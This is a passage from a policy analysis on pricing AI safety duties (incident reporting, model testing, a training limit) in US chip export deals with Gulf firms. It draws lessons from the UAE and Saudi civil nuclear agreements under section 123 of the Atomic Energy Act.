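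Under a reporting duty, disclosing company secrets costs more than staff. A government that wants to make the duty cheaper should therefore protect those secrets before it cuts paperwork. Staff costs would barely rise at a larger site, so reporting would take an even smaller share of the value of a one-gigawatt campus.

The training limit is the hardest of the three to price. If the company could rent all the freed capacity to other customers, the limit would cost no more than reporting. If it could rent none of it, it would lose a fifth of its revenue, and the limit would cost about $3.5 billion.

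Humain could fill some of its buildings with Chinese chips. Suppose a site equipped that way were worth $5 billion, which is generous given how few chips Huawei has to sell. The American-equipped site would be worth about $9.1 billion even with the training limit, so Humain should accept the limit. Refusing would make sense only if Saudi Arabia valued the freedom to train above the ceiling at more than $4 billion for this one site, beyond the business it would lose under the limit. It might, if it wants a national frontier model. Rental prices don't measure the value of that ambition, so a financial calculation is more reliable for reporting and testing than for a training limit.

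### What Washington would give up

By these figures, Washington would not have to compensate Humain for accepting any of the duties. Humain's negotiators would probably ask for something anyway, most obviously a smaller investment commitment. The Star reported that the UAE agreed to match chip shipments dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. At about $40,000 each, 35,000 chips cost $1.4 billion. If a Gulf state on similar terms asked to reduce its promised investment by the full cost of a duty, the reduction would be about 5 percent of the matching sum for reporting, 31 percent for testing and about two-thirds for a training limit. The United States would lose less than this if some of the promised investment was going to happen anyway.

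Faster licensing would be a better concession. A finished site that opened a month sooner would gain about $59 million, which nearly covers the cost of the reporting duty. Washington would need to provide little more than extra staff time at BIS. This could work for Humain, but not for G42 while G42 needs no license.

Washington should not pay by loosening its terms on diversion, because auditors would use the same chip counts to enforce the safety duty.

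The safety gain is too uncertain to estimate, but one can calculate how large it would need to be to justify the cost. Suppose Washington covered the full cost of each duty, and the catastrophe it wanted to prevent would do $100 billion in damage. Over twelve years, the reporting duty would have to lower the chance of that catastrophe by 0.07 percentage points, the testing duty by 0.43 points and the training limit by 0.92 points. For damage of $1 billion, the minimum in California's law, reporting would have to lower the chance by almost 7 points, which is implausible for a single site. The case for these duties therefore depends on preventing very large disasters. Applying them to a site that only answers customers' questions would bring little safety gain, though such a site would also never have to pay for tests.

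### How the UAE accepted nuclear limits

Civil nuclear cooperation shows how a safety condition fares when US law requires one. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, a country that wants major nuclear cooperation with the United States must accept nine nonproliferation terms (Arms Control Association 2026). They include permanent safeguards on what the United States supplies, through inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The partner may not use the supplies for military purposes, and the United States can demand them back if the partner tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement. The president can exempt a deal from any of these terms, but Congress must then vote to approve the deal.

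The law does not require a partner to give up enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can produce material for a bomb, but the UAE agreed to give up both in its 2009 agreement. In a message included in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), President Obama called this the first such obligation a US partner had accepted in a deal of this type. The UAE also had to bring the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force before the US would license any exports. The protocol lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and look for undeclared activities.

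The UAE gave up little by accepting the ban because it had already announced in 2008 that it would rely on imported fuel. The agreement turned that policy into a legal duty. In return, the United States promised not to give the UAE's neighbors better terms and to try to keep the fuel supply reliable.

If the UAE materially broke the ban, the United States could stop cooperating, end the agreement with 90 days' notice and require the return of what it had supplied. It would have to pay fair market value for anything it took back. If the breach was accidental and correctable, the United States would have to try to give the UAE time to correct it.

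### How Saudi Arabia got softer terms

Saudi Arabia wanted to produce its own nuclear fuel, so the same conditions would have required a much greater sacrifice. It refused to give up enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol, and the talks lasted over a decade. It also had other possible suppliers, and had sought bids for its first two reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies.

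The Trump administration dropped both demands. Marco Rubio had co-written a Senate bill that would have required them, but as secretary of state he helped send Congress a deal without them. The two governments finished signing the agreement on July 22, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, it allows enrichment in Saudi Arabia after a two-year joint study if both governments then consent in writing. The initial limit is 5 percent uranium-235, roughly reactor grade, but the two governments could raise it to 20 percent after another study.

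A special safeguards agreement takes the place of the Additional Protocol. It allows IAEA inspections at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites involved in cooperation with the United States. It does not appear to let inspectors visit undeclared facilities elsewhere in the kingdom.

The administration sent the agreement to Congress on August 24, and it takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress blocks it. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution to block it in October (Senator Jeff Merkley's office, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). The Express Tribune reported on December 2 that the sponsors expected a Senate vote within days, but that the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers (*US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). AGSI expects the agreement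 to come into force later in December, although the Democratic Congress that takes office in January could make it difficult to carry out (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and recognizing Israel, although the text contains no such condition.

The Arms Control Association points out that the UAE may now have grounds to reopen its own agreement because its neighbor is getting better terms. The UAE could use the promise that helped win its consent in 2009 to undo the ban.

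### What carries over to chips

The acceptance condition explains much of the difference between the two nuclear deals. Both states faced similar demands, but the UAE had already decided against enrichment and Saudi Arabia had not. In the chip deals, the closest match to the Emirati case would be a clause holding G42 to the safety framework it has already published. A training limit on MBZUAI would be more like asking Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment.

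Several terms of the 2009 agreement would suit a chip deal:

- *Duties before exports.* The UAE had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before exports began. BIS could likewise require a working channel for incident reports before the first shipment.
- *A right of return.* A buyback clause would give BIS some hold over installed chips, although the host would still have to let them leave. Buying back 35,000 chips would cost at most about $1.4 billion, and less each year as they aged.
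- *Coverage of the whole country.* The UAE accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, while the new Saudi safeguards cover only sites linked to American cooperation. A duty that applies only to exported American chips has the same gap as the Saudi version, since a developer could train on other hardware.

Drafters should be more careful with promises of equal treatment. The UAE will probably want such a promise, but if Saudi Arabia later gets a chip deal without a safety duty, the UAE could demand release from its own. Washington could avoid this by negotiating with both states together, or by promising only to consult the UAE if a neighbor gets better terms.

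The United States has a stronger position in chips than in reactors. Companies from at least four other countries were potential suppliers of Saudi Arabia's first reactors, whereas China cannot yet equip a frontier-scale data center in the Gulf. A buyer also loses more by holding out on chips. Saudi Arabia can generate electricity from oil and gas while it waits for nuclear power, but an AI company that waited ten years for chips would miss at least two generations of them.

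Nuclear suppliers do have the advantage of having agreed on common terms. The 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have nonbinding guidelines that call for the Additional Protocol or a similar arrangement before a state receives enrichment technology. Chip suppliers have no shared guidelines on AI safety. This gap would matter more if Chinese chips became competitive.

Inspection is much harder to copy. Most states already accept the IAEA, and its inspectors can measure uranium. No international body has similar authority over AI models, whose abilities are harder to measure. But the 2009 agreement contains a useful fallback. If IAEA safeguards failed and no equivalent replaced them, the United States could choose inspectors to visit every place needed to account for the material. The UAE could send its own officials with them but could not unreasonably reject the inspectors chosen.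 It has therefore accepted in principle that inspectors chosen by the United States may enter sensitive sites.

The biggest difference is that the law requires a president who wants to sell reactors to negotiate nonproliferation terms, but no statute requires a safety term in a chip deal.

The Saudi agreement also shows that the strength of a legal requirement depends on how hard it is to waive. The administration kept the nine terms in section 123 because dropping any of them would have required a vote of approval in Congress. A 2019 law also made the Additional Protocol a condition, but the Arms Control Association explains that the president could waive it by sending Congress a report, and Trump did so in November 2025. According to Hancock, lawmakers want to add several chip-control bills to this year's defense authorization act. If they include a safety requirement, they should let the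 president waive it only if Congress votes to approve.
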